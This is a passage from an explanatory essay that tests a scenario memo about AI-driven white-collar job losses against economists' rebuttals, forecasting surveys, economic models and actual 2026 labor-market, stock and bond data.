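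In the near future, the care worker's position is better than Albrecht's numbers suggest. AI can't wash or lift a patient without a capable robot, so for now it doesn't limit her pay. Some customers will also pay extra for a person. AEI points out that people pay for live music and personal trainers when recordings and apps are cheaper, and it expects them to want human caregivers for their parents. People probably care more about who looks after their mother than about who sells their house, so what Citrini's narrator says of personal ties with estate agents, that they are "friction with a friendly face", may not apply to caregivers.

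Wages in care could still fall if many former office workers applied for the same jobs. Albrecht concedes that wages "may fall" in the work people keep, and describes this as the adjustment that makes workers competitive. The product manager in the memo made that adjustment when she took a large pay cut to drive for Uber. Comparative advantage explains why she has a job at all, so it is a good reply to anyone who predicts permanent unemployment for most people, but it does not refute Citrini's claim about lost careers.

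### How the bank-teller story ended

Albrecht supports his case with bank tellers, whose numbers grew after banks installed cash machines. Citrini's narrator tells the same story as the best example of the view he rejects, but neither mentions what happened to tellers later.

An American bank installed its first cash machine in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). There were about 100,000 machines by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015. The economist James Bessen made the example of bank tellers famous in a book that year. He argued more generally in *Toil and Technology* (2015), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that technology was moving workers into new jobs rather than replacing them entirely.

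Oks (2026) gives the fullest account in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, an essay that appeared two weeks after the memo. A withdrawal or deposit cost a bank 27 cents at an ATM and $1.07 with a teller. As ATMs spread, the average branch went from 21 tellers to about 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose. Tellers also spent more time selling credit cards and loans.

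Banks opened more branches partly because branches had become cheaper to run. States and the federal government were also relaxing the rules on where banks could open, as Autor noted in an earlier paper that Oks quotes. Autor reported that tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. When tellers per branch fall by a third, banks need 50% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. On those figures, the new branches roughly made up for the lost jobs, partly because of a change in the law unrelated to cash machines.

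The number of full-time tellers in the United States then fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Oks attributes the decline to smartphones, which let customers pay bills and deposit checks without visiting a bank. The number of branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30%. *Automated Teller Machine*, a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, also attributes the loss of branches largely to digital banking.

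Official figures that include part-time jobs are higher but show the same trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* lists 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a 13% fall by 2035. Even so, people still repeat the happier version of the story. Vice President J. D. Vance told an interviewer that America has more tellers now than when the cash machine arrived, but Oks shows that this is wrong. In August, Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, still used tellers to explain AI's effect on jobs, under a headline that described it as "still in an ATM phase". He wrote that people who had expected cash machines to make tellers obsolete were "only partially correct".

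Oks argues that the cash machine took over some tasks inside a bank branch, but people were still needed for the rest. The smartphone removed the reason to visit the branch, so the remaining tasks went too. He expects AI to have its largest effect the way the smartphone did, when companies reorganize around it, but he doesn't think mass job losses are imminent.

The memo contains both kinds of change. A company that gives an AI system part of an analyst's work is doing what banks did when they installed cash machines, and it may end up wanting more analysts. A shopper whose AI agent compares every price no longer needs the booking site, and the people who ran the site lose their jobs whether or not AI could do them. The history of bank tellers suggests that the second kind of change is more dangerous for workers, which supports Citrini's argument. But that change came four decades after the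 first cash machine, and teller jobs then took 12 years to fall by half.

### Decades of flat wages

Even if AI creates enough jobs, their pay may take a long time to rise. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst at the investment firm SK Ventures, made this point to the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong in the week of the selloff, citing "Engels' pause". The economic historian Robert Allen gave that name to a period of the Industrial Revolution, in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per head grew while wages stagnated. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, observed this at the time. Lichtenberg reported that Armstrong, who had mostly sided with Citrini's critics, thought this history could lend the scenario some support.

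The pause suggests that new jobs alone are not a sufficient answer. Factories employed people in new kinds of work, but wages still failed to keep up with output. Allen told Armstrong by email that he thinks a similar pause in the United States and Britain began in the early 1970s. If he is right, that pause covers the same years in which nearly a fifth of American workers moved into new kinds of jobs. Economists disagree about how far American pay has lagged behind output, partly because they measure inflation and benefits differently. But Autor and colleagues report that labor's share of US income fell by about six percentage points after the early 2000s, despite the new kinds of work.

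This would have to happen much faster in Citrini's scenario. If wages stayed flat while output per worker grew by 1% a year, the labor share would take about 20 years to fall from 56% to 46%. The scenario has the same fall taking four years, which would require output per worker to grow by about 5% a year with no rise in pay.

Engels' pause also counts against the crash in the memo. British output kept growing while wages stood still, so spending and investment by other people was enough to buy what the factories made. The pause is better evidence for a long period in which owners gain and workers don't. Irigoyen and Gabriel allow for something like this, writing that AI could raise total output even if labor's share declines. If pay took 20 years to catch up, a professional who lost her career at 45 would be 65 by then.

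## How widely economists shared the rebuttals: statements, surveys and models

On 24 February, two days after the memo came out, Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Bloomberg that the memo "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* (2026). He argued that AI will either raise production, income and spending together or fail to live up to its promise. This is Albrecht's accounting argument in brief, and it has the same gap, since people may not spend the new income.

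Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said the same day that the memo overstated the effect on jobs. Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (Curran, 2026) quotes him as saying, "AI is a tool. It's not going to replace us as human beings." His reason, according to Allwork.Space's *Fed’s Waller Calls AI “Unsettling” For Workers* (2026), is that people have always learned to control new tools and manage their risks, which is more a statement of confidence than an argument about how the job market works.

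Fed governor Lisa Cook (2026) was less reassuring in a speech that day, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, though she didn't mention Citrini. She warned that AI might destroy jobs before it creates new ones, and that interest-rate cuts might not help. For example, AI could make the economy grow quickly while many accountants lose their jobs. Lower rates would lead people to spend more, but the employers with vacancies would want nurses and electricians, so wages and prices would rise and the accountants would stay unemployed. This is another reason to doubt that the rate cuts Cowen relied on would save many jobs.

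### Market economists and commentators

Economists who advise investors mostly sided with the White House. Cingari (2026), in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, collected several of their replies on 24 February:

- Peter Williams of 22V Research saw no sign of a collapse in hiring plans. Advertisements for white-collar jobs had stabilized after more than two years of weakness, and companies mentioned layoffs on earnings calls much less often than in early 2023.
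- Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research relied on Say's Law, as Cowen did. He added that the US economy was short of supply rather than demand, and that the Fed had room to cut rates.
- Ed Yardeni, a veteran stock market strategist, thought AI was making workers more productive rather than "extinct". He kept his forecast that the S&P 500 would reach 10,000 by the end of the decade.
- Joachim Klement, a strategist in London, said that gloomy stories sell. He cited research in which investors paid more for a story about a recession than for the forecast itself. This might explain why the memo spread, but it has no bearing on whether Citrini is right.

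Neil Shearing, chief economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, came closest to accepting Citrini's argument about demand. Shearing (2026), in *On that AI “doom loop”*, made the familiar point that customers gain what a travel agency loses. But he called it a "plausible risk" that a few technology firms would collect most of the gains and save them, which would reduce spending and raise unemployment. He expected governments to respond by taxing those profits and spending the money, citing the pandemic as evidence that they can act on the necessary scale.

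The economist Brad DeLong made no such concession. In a passage that Josh Barro quoted in his newsletter, Very Serious, DeLong wrote that nothing in the memo explains why a large gain in productivity would make consumption collapse. In early March the Wall Street Journal columnist Greg Ip argued from history in *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026) that new technology always puts some people out of work, but makes other workers more productive, creates new businesses, and lowers prices so that people can buy more of other things.

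Noah Smith held a similar view before the memo. In *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy*, Smith (2025) wrote that every previous panic about AI and jobs had been a false alarm, though he acknowledged that the next one might not be. In his Noahpinion post on the memo, he could think of two "vaguely plausible" ways AI could crash the economy, but thought neither was very likely.

The rebuttals were popular, but most of these economists relied on the same two arguments, that income has to go somewhere and that the job market was still healthy. Repeating these arguments doesn't make them stronger. None of the economists gave a probability, so it is hard to tell how likely they thought something like Citrini's scenario was.

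### What 69 economists expected

A survey published in March provides those probabilities. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the Chicago Fed, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities asked 69 economists to predict the state of the US economy in 2030 and 2050. They put the same questions to 52 AI specialists from AI companies or policy institutes and to 38 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. They also surveyed 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

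The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Nearly all respondents must have answered before the Citrini memo existed, so the results are not a reaction to it.

Respondents first gave forecasts based on all their beliefs about the future. They then forecast the same figures under three levels of AI ability in 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, it does better than people at most mental and physical work, including all freelance programming and office support. The scenarios describe only what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, so respondents had to judge how widely companies would use it.

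On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows median forecasts. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
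| Participation rate in 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Participation rate in 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was about 5%, or 6% if AI progressed rapidly and became better than people at most work. Both figures are much lower than the 10.2% in the memo.

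But the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. The economists forecast that participation in 2030 will be 2.4 points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress, a difference of about 6 million people. If those people were still looking for jobs, unemployment would be between 9% and 10%. This is a rough calculation from separate medians, and some of the 6 million might be glad to stop working. Still, the economists' rapid scenario is closer to Citrini's than it looks from the 6% unemployment rate alone, although it comes a year and a half later.

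The median forecasts also don't show how unsure the economists were. Karger and colleagues asked for low and high forecasts too, and combined the answers into a single probability distribution. It gives a 10% chance that participation will be below 56.9% in 2030, which would mean at least 11 million fewer people in the workforce than the median forecast. In the memo, about 10 million more people are unemployed. James van Geelen later gave his scenario a probability of 10% to 15%, so the economists as a group were not much more confident than he was that losses on this scale wouldn't happen. But their forecasts ran to 2030, which allowed more time than his scenario, and some of them may have been thinking of causes other than AI.

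They disagreed with Citrini much more clearly about economic growth. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that growth would average less than 0.7% a year up to 2030. Assuming rapid AI progress, they gave the same chance to growth below 1.2%. Better AI made them more worried about jobs but less worried about very weak growth, whereas in Citrini's scenario job losses make the economy shrink. A five-year average could still hide a short recession followed by a strong recovery.

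Their written reasons were similar to Rajan's and Flight's. The most common was that companies would take a long time to make good use of AI, as they did with electricity and personal computers. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars.

Karger and colleagues found that the forecasts differed mostly because forecasters disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. This suggests that better models alone won't settle the argument between Citrini and its critics, since two economists can agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still expect very different numbers of jobs.

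The economists also expected white-collar work's share of the labor force to rise from 20.4% to 21% by 2030, and to stay at about that level if AI progress was rapid. The survey defined white-collar work narrowly, as business and analytical roles, whereas Citrini counts half of all jobs. Many of the other jobs Citrini counts are presumably clerical, and most of the economists expected clerical jobs to decline.

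The Institute's summary calls the 69 "leading economists", but only two of them came from a group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and about 3% finished the survey. Those who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though correcting for experience and region made little difference to the results. The 14% estimate for rapid progress also predates everything AI developers have released since February 2026.

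Most of the economists (72%) supported government retraining for workers in jobs at high risk of automation, while 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. They expected a basic income to lower labor force participation by two percentage points. Retraining makes sense if displaced workers mainly need new skills, but it would do less to solve the problem Shah and Imas want to address, which is that too little income reaches people who will spend it. The economists gave the retraining program only a 10% chance of becoming law.

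### A change of tone in April

Within days of the survey's publication, The New York Times reported that economists were becoming more worried. The article called the change "subtle", which is milder than the headline on the Oman Observer's reprint, *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). It said that most economists still saw little evidence of AI disrupting the job market, but more of them now thought it could happen soon. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania said that AI had not yet affected jobs or radically changed productivity, "but I think it's coming."

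Several had changed their minds after using the technology. For Alex Imas, the turning point was the first model that could reason step by step, in late 2024. For others, it was Claude Code and the AI agents of the preceding months. Molly Kinder, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, found she no longer needed anyone to do the basic research she used to give college students. These experiences are good evidence of what AI can do, but an economist working alone can adopt a new tool much more easily than a bank or a hospital.

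Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, made that objection. She said there was "plenty of technology that could have changed things and didn't" and pointed out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have replaced them. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford agreed that productivity gains from new technology sometimes take decades to appear, but didn't expect AI to take that long.

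Anton Korinek, then at the University of Virginia and about to join Anthropic, raised a different concern. Unemployment benefits and similar programs help people through temporary shocks, but he thought this one might be permanent.

The economists in the article had become more open to Citrini's claim about jobs, but they did not accept its claim about demand, and none predicted that weak spending would bring down the economy.

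### Ezra Klein on why many still doubted mass joblessness

A month later, the columnist Ezra Klein reported in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* that most economists he followed remained "quite skeptical" of mass unemployment. But he also cited a March poll in which 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier.

His first reason comes from an essay by Imas, who argues that something is always scarce and that people pay well for it. Food was once scarce, then manufactured goods, then expert knowledge. If AI makes knowledge cheap, people will spend more on what only other people can provide, as AEI also expects. As people get richer, they already spend more on things like tutors who know their children and doctors who make house calls.

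This answers the objection that people will run out of things to want, which was a central assumption in Imas's January model. But someone still has to be able to afford the tutors. In the memo, the well-paid professionals who hire them are losing their jobs, so the demand would have to come from the owners of AI.

Klein's second reason is that cheaper work can create more work. The first electronic spreadsheet came out in 1979 and did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days. The number of accountants then quadrupled over 40 years, because businesses wanted far more financial analysis once it became cheap. But that is growth of only about 3.5% a year, which is little evidence of what would happen if an office lost a large part of its work within two years.

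Klein still expected AI to take some jobs, and thought governments might handle that badly. In his view, losing 8 million jobs could be harder to deal with than losing 80 million, because the larger loss would force Congress to act, as the pandemic did. When competition from China eliminated about 2 million American jobs, the government did very little for the people affected. The memo's figure of 10 million is close to Klein's smaller number, which makes its depiction of a slow, quarreling Congress more believable, although the real Congress did pass a stimulus law in 2009.

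By late summer, some of the economists who took AI most seriously sounded calmer. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) reported that Brynjolfsson had told The Washington Post there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", although he expected entry-level jobs to suffer. On Labor Day, Smith's *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026) repeated his view that AI was not pushing people out of work. In November, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggested that AI would take over many tasks but perhaps not whole jobs.

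### AI that learns from the people it replaces

Some economists had meanwhile built models in which job losses are at least as large as Citrini's. Wang and Wong wrote one of them, *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (2026), for the Richmond Fed in the month the memo appeared. In their model, AI learns from workers and makes them more productive, but the learning also makes it better able to work without them. The employer and the worker then have to renegotiate, and if they can't agree, AI replaces the worker.

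Suppose a claims handler earns $200 a day. With software that has learned from her work, she and the software are worth $500 a day to the insurer. The software alone is worth $350, so keeping her adds only $150. The insurer won't pay her more than that, which means a pay cut of at least a quarter. If she can't accept that, she loses her job because the software learned from her work, even though she is more productive than ever.

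With values chosen to match US data, productivity triples in the model and employment falls by 23%, with half of the loss coming within five years. If that half were spread evenly over the five years, employment would fall by about 5.4% in the 28 months that the memo covers. That is close to the fall of about 6% implied by the memo's rise in unemployment to 10.2%.

The model and Citrini's scenario differ greatly on output. In the model, people lose their jobs because bargaining fails, but if each worker produces three times as much and 77% as many people work, the economy produces about 2.3 times as much as before. The model therefore supports Citrini on the number of jobs at risk, but not on the idea that losing them must shrink the economy.

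The 23% is not a firm prediction, because the economy in the model can settle into one of three states. In the first, there is no AI. In the second, AI has limited abilities, and companies create more jobs but unemployment is higher. In the third, AI improves without limit, the economy keeps growing and employment rises. Plausible parameter values can lead to more than one of these outcomes, or to repeated cycles in productivity and unemployment. Wang and Wong take this as a sign of how uncertain the effects of AI are.

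They also find that employers and workers bargaining on their own don't reach the best result for society, and they recommend subsidies for jobs that AI might take. Fornaro and Wolf also suggested employment subsidies, but because they were worried about weak demand.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The model with numbers closest to the memo's came from Anthropic, whose research institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) in September. The paper works out what would happen to jobs and growth by 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. The economists present the scenarios as illustrations and give no probabilities.

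They divide workers into two groups. Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff hold 62% of jobs, and AI can do some of their tasks. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, does work that AI doesn't directly affect. AI raises output but removes office jobs, and the people who lose them must look for other work. Each scenario sets how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them.

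| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Citrini memo, June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% | not given |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% | not given |
| Share of that use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% | not given |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | in recession |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 46% |
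| Unemployment, office group | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | not given |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 10.2% |

Only the extreme-change scenario produces unemployment as high as in the memo. It assumes AI does 30% of all work in the economy by 2030 (60% of the half within its reach) and creates no new tasks for people. It also assumes displaced office workers find it much harder than usual to move into other occupations. The two milder scenarios assume AI creates some new tasks, and unemployment stays below 5% in both.

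The extreme scenario also has almost the same labor share as the memo, although it starts from 60% instead of 56%. Yet its economy is growing by 15.4% a year, because Korinek and colleagues leave out financial crises and any effect of job losses on total spending, and so assume that everything the economy can produce is sold. Their results therefore can't show whether the memo's displacement spiral would happen, but they do show that unemployment could pass 10% without one if AI took over office work fast enough. Adding weak spending to the model would probably raise unemployment further.

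The 11.9% also depends heavily on how quickly office pay falls. The model has a wage at which everyone who wants an office job can find one, and AI lowers it. The economists assume that actual pay closes half of the remaining gap each year. They tried other speeds for the extreme scenario:

| How office pay adjusts | Office pay in 2030, compared with no AI | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|
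| Immediately | 42% lower | 3.1% |
| Half of the gap each year | 11.5% lower | 11.9% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | 2.8% higher | 15.2% |

If pay adjusts immediately, unemployment is lower than when the memo came out, and office workers earn 42% less than they would have without AI. Many of Citrini's critics argued that people would find work. In this version of the scenario they would be right, but low unemployment would be weak evidence that professionals had escaped harm.

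In the model's extreme scenario, workers outside the office group earn 34% more than they would have without AI. Citrini's memo describes almost the opposite, with former professionals driving for Uber and pushing down drivers' earnings. Pay rises in the model because AI makes designs and paperwork cheaper, which increases demand for the building and repair work that goes with them, and too few people can do that work. But this result also assumes that customers have money to spend and that robots don't improve quickly, while in the memo self-driving vehicles are already replacing drivers. Another optimistic assumption is that a former manager who switches occupations immediately earns as much as an experienced electrician.

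Flight expected a shortage of computing to protect workers by slowing automation. Korinek and colleagues keep the pace of automation the same and find that a shortage of computers and other capital hurts workers, because the owners of capital can charge more for it. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 10% higher than without AI under their usual assumption about capital supply, but 9% lower if capital is much harder to expand. Flight's argument therefore works only if the shortage slows layoffs.

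In the model's extreme case, restoring what office workers had lost would take about 9% of GDP a year, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare. Replacing the lost wages in the memo would cost a similar share. But the economy in the model would be a third larger than without AI, so other people could pay and still be better off, whereas in the memo the government would have to find the money during a recession.

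In August the economists also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do by 2030, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was 4.6% unemployment, the same as in the substantial-change scenario. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in 2025 of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years, a range that only the extreme scenario reaches.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the September paper, had written in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American job market. According to the paper, this is only mildly reassuring because its three scenarios start from the same figures for AI use in mid-2026 and hardly differ until the end of 2027, so all three would produce a calm job market in 2026.

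## The memo's dates for 2026 compared with what happened

In Citrini's scenario, 2026 looks like a fairly good year. Share prices and profits rise until October, and only a few figures show signs of trouble. Anyone can now compare those figures with the real ones.

| Citrini's 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 near 8,000 by October | 7,728 on 28 October; 7,297 on 4 December |
| Nasdaq above 30,000 by October | Nasdaq 100 at 29,561 on 28 October; Nasdaq composite at 24,187 on 4 December |
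| Nominal GDP growth in the mid-to-high single digits | Roughly 8% a year in the third quarter (4.3% plus inflation) |
| Real wages falling for most of the year | Hourly pay up 3.0% in the year to November, prices up 3.7% |
| Fewer than 5.5 million job openings in October | 7.74 million |
| About 1.7 unemployed people per opening in October | About 0.9 |
| White-collar job postings falling sharply in November and December | Openings rose in finance and professional services in October |
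| ServiceNow's growth in new contracts slows from 23% to 14% | Growth in contracted revenue of 21%, expected to slow to 18.5% |
| ServiceNow cuts 15% of its staff | No such cut in news reports of its results |
| ServiceNow's shares fall 18% | Down more than 24% the day after the results |
| Ten-year Treasury yield starts to fall from 4.3% toward 3.2% | 5.02% on 4 December |

Citrini was roughly right about the boom and mostly wrong about the warning signs.

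### Share prices and growth

The S&P 500 closed at 7,727.60 on 28 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). That was about three-quarters of the way from its 23 February level to 8,000. Citrini doesn't say which Nasdaq index it means. The Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest companies outside finance, was within 2% of 30,000. The broader composite, which news reports usually quote, would have to rise 24% from its December level to reach 30,000.

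The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September, helped by investment in AI, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). But a good year for shares and output is weak evidence for the memo because many of its critics expected one too, so the useful tests are the predictions on which they disagreed.

One of those came after October, when the memo has the stock market moving sideways because good news about AI offsets bad news about the economy. In reality, AI companies pulled the market down. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.5% and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 7.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia faced questions in the Senate about where its chips had ended up, and reportedly would miss a deadline for its quarterly accounts. OpenAI's annualized revenue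 had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its own target. Most shares outside technology held up better. The memo has companies buying more AI every quarter, so flat revenue at one of the two best-known sellers doesn't fit it well, although price cuts can hold revenue down while use grows.

### Job openings

The memo's first clear sign of trouble is a fall in job openings in October. The Labor Department counted 7.739 million openings that month, 41% above Citrini's ceiling, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). About 7 million people were unemployed, so there were more openings than unemployed people. Rugaber (2026), in *US job postings jumped sharply in September*, noted that there had been fewer openings than unemployed people a year earlier.

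Citrini's two figures for October imply an unemployment rate of about 5.5%, though the memo doesn't state it. With 1.7 unemployed people for each of 5.5 million openings, about 9.4 million people would be out of work. The actual rate in October was 4.1%.

Citrini expected white-collar openings to collapse while those in construction, health care and the trades held steady. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported nearly the reverse. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Total openings rose by only 214,000, so those in the rest of the economy fell by about 56,000. The memo's headline about white-collar postings is set in November and December, which the official count doesn't cover yet. Professional and business services includes temporary agency jobs as well as engineers and accountants.

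Citrini was right that hiring would be "anemic". Employers took on 5.365 million people in October, or 3.4% of the workforce, and only 2.1% of workers quit, a sign that few were confident of finding something better. But as Rugaber points out, hiring had been slow for nearly three years, so the slowdown began well before the AI layoffs that the memo places in early 2026. Layoffs were close to a record low, at 1% of the workforce, so people who had jobs were fairly safe. In the memo's spiral, by contrast, people with well-paid jobs lose them or fear they will, and stop spending.

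Citrini was also right about pay, at least in the latest figures. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that hourly wages rose by 3% in a year and prices by 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less. But the cause was different, because in the memo former professionals compete for service jobs and push wages down, while in 2026 a conflict with Iran raised energy prices.

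### The November jobs report

The latest monthly figures are worse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weakness to high interest rates and inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its estimate of September's job gains from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over the three months to November.

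Most of the losses were outside office work. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, which Rainey attributed partly to investment in AI. Restaurants and hotels might lose jobs if professionals spent less, as they do in the memo, but professionals would need a reason to spend less, and layoffs were low.

Unemployment fell to 4.0%, mostly because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the jobs report "awesomely strong", since almost everyone who wanted a job had one, but James Knightley of ING Bank pointed out that the rate had fallen more because people stopped looking for work than because employers were hiring.

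Knightley's point affects the comparison with the memo because the participation rate fell from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 61.8% in November. That is already half the fall that Karger and colleagues' economists expected by 2030. If participation had stayed at 62.6% and all the extra people were looking for work, unemployment would be about 5.3%. That figure overstates the problem because baby boomers are retiring and immigration has fallen sharply. Even so, it is about half of the memo's 10.2%.

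### ServiceNow's results

Citrini's example of how the trouble starts is ServiceNow, which sells software that large firms use to handle requests to their IT and other departments. In the memo, ServiceNow loses licenses when its clients lay off staff, and then makes cuts of its own.

ServiceNow published its actual third-quarter results on 28 October. 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3净利润同比下滑近45%至2.77亿美元 股价盘后跌超18%* (2026) reported that its shares fell by more than 18% that evening. This was close to the 18% in the memo's invented headline. The shares fell further the next day, and 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* put the loss at more than 24% and said the results had dragged down other software stocks, including Workday and Salesforce.

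ServiceNow's revenue, however, was 20.5% higher than a year earlier. Profit fell by about 45%, but 24/7 Wall St. attributed the lower profit margins to the cost of acquisitions, and 钛媒体 mentioned debt from buying Armis, a security firm. ServiceNow also raised its 2026 target for new AI contracts to $1.7 billion. It expected fourth-quarter subscription revenue to grow by 21.5%, according to 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

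Investors seem to have worried about growth after that. EconoTimes' *ServiceNow Stock Falls $2.88 to Close at $99.37 on NYSE* (2026) reported that the company expected growth in its contracted revenue for the next 12 months to slow from 21% to 18.5%. Citrini's slowdown, from 23% to 14%, is in new contracts alone. Contracted revenue also includes earlier deals, so it reacts more slowly, and growth in new business may have fallen by more than 2.5 points. Still, Citrini predicted investors' mood about software much better than the software business itself, since ServiceNow was growing quickly and selling more AI, and its clients weren't dismissing enough staff to cost it many licenses.

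### Bond yields

In the memo, bond investors notice the problem before anyone else, and yields fall because they expect weaker spending and lower interest rates.

The ten-year yield rose instead. It was 5.08% on 2 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues*, 2026) and slipped to 5.02% two days later, when the poor jobs report eased investors' fear of higher rates (Choe, *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks*, 2026). Traders still saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates on 9 December.

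This is the memo's largest miss, but also the hardest to interpret, because an oil shock raises prices and interest rates regardless of AI, and the memo doesn't include a war. High rates fit the early investment boom in Fornaro and Wolf's model. They also mean that the Fed could cut rates a long way if spending collapsed, as Cowen argued, though it would hesitate with inflation at 3.7%.

### Whether AI has cost people jobs

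National totals can hide losses in the occupations that AI affects most. Researchers have looked for those losses in several ways, and *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reviews the results. One of the review's three authors, Erika McEntarfer, ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025.

The simplest test sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do, then compares the change in unemployment. Between 2022 and 2026 the rate rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, the rate should have risen clearly more in the most exposed group.

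The test has three weaknesses. The exposure scores date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so they may rank some occupations wrongly. A product manager who now drives for Uber counts as employed. And government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison leaves out unemployed graduates who have never had one.

Studies of companies show similar results. Only 5% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. In an Atlanta Fed survey, 80% of executives said AI had changed neither their headcount nor their productivity. A large Danish study linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records and found that people's tasks had changed but their hours and earnings had not. Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, found that employment grew by 10% in the two years after a firm adopted AI. Ramp's result is weaker evidence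 than it seems, because growing firms have more money for new software and Ramp's customers lean toward technology.

Some companies did announce layoffs and blame AI. SIEPR notes that executives and economists doubt many of these explanations, since a company may have hired too many people during the pandemic or may want cash to invest in AI. Human resources managers reported that firms combine roles or leave vacancies unfilled when AI can do much of the work.

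### Recent graduates

Unfilled vacancies would hurt people looking for their first job. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. That increase is about twice the rise in either occupational group above, though over a slightly different period.

The best-known evidence that AI is responsible comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age at the same firms for five years. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment fell among young software developers and customer service representatives, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. The age comparison helps rule out a slump in demand for software as the cause, since that should hurt developers of every age.

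But a company that wants to shrink for any reason often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, which hurts young workers most. Tracking the same firms also leaves out start-ups founded later, which may have hired some young developers.

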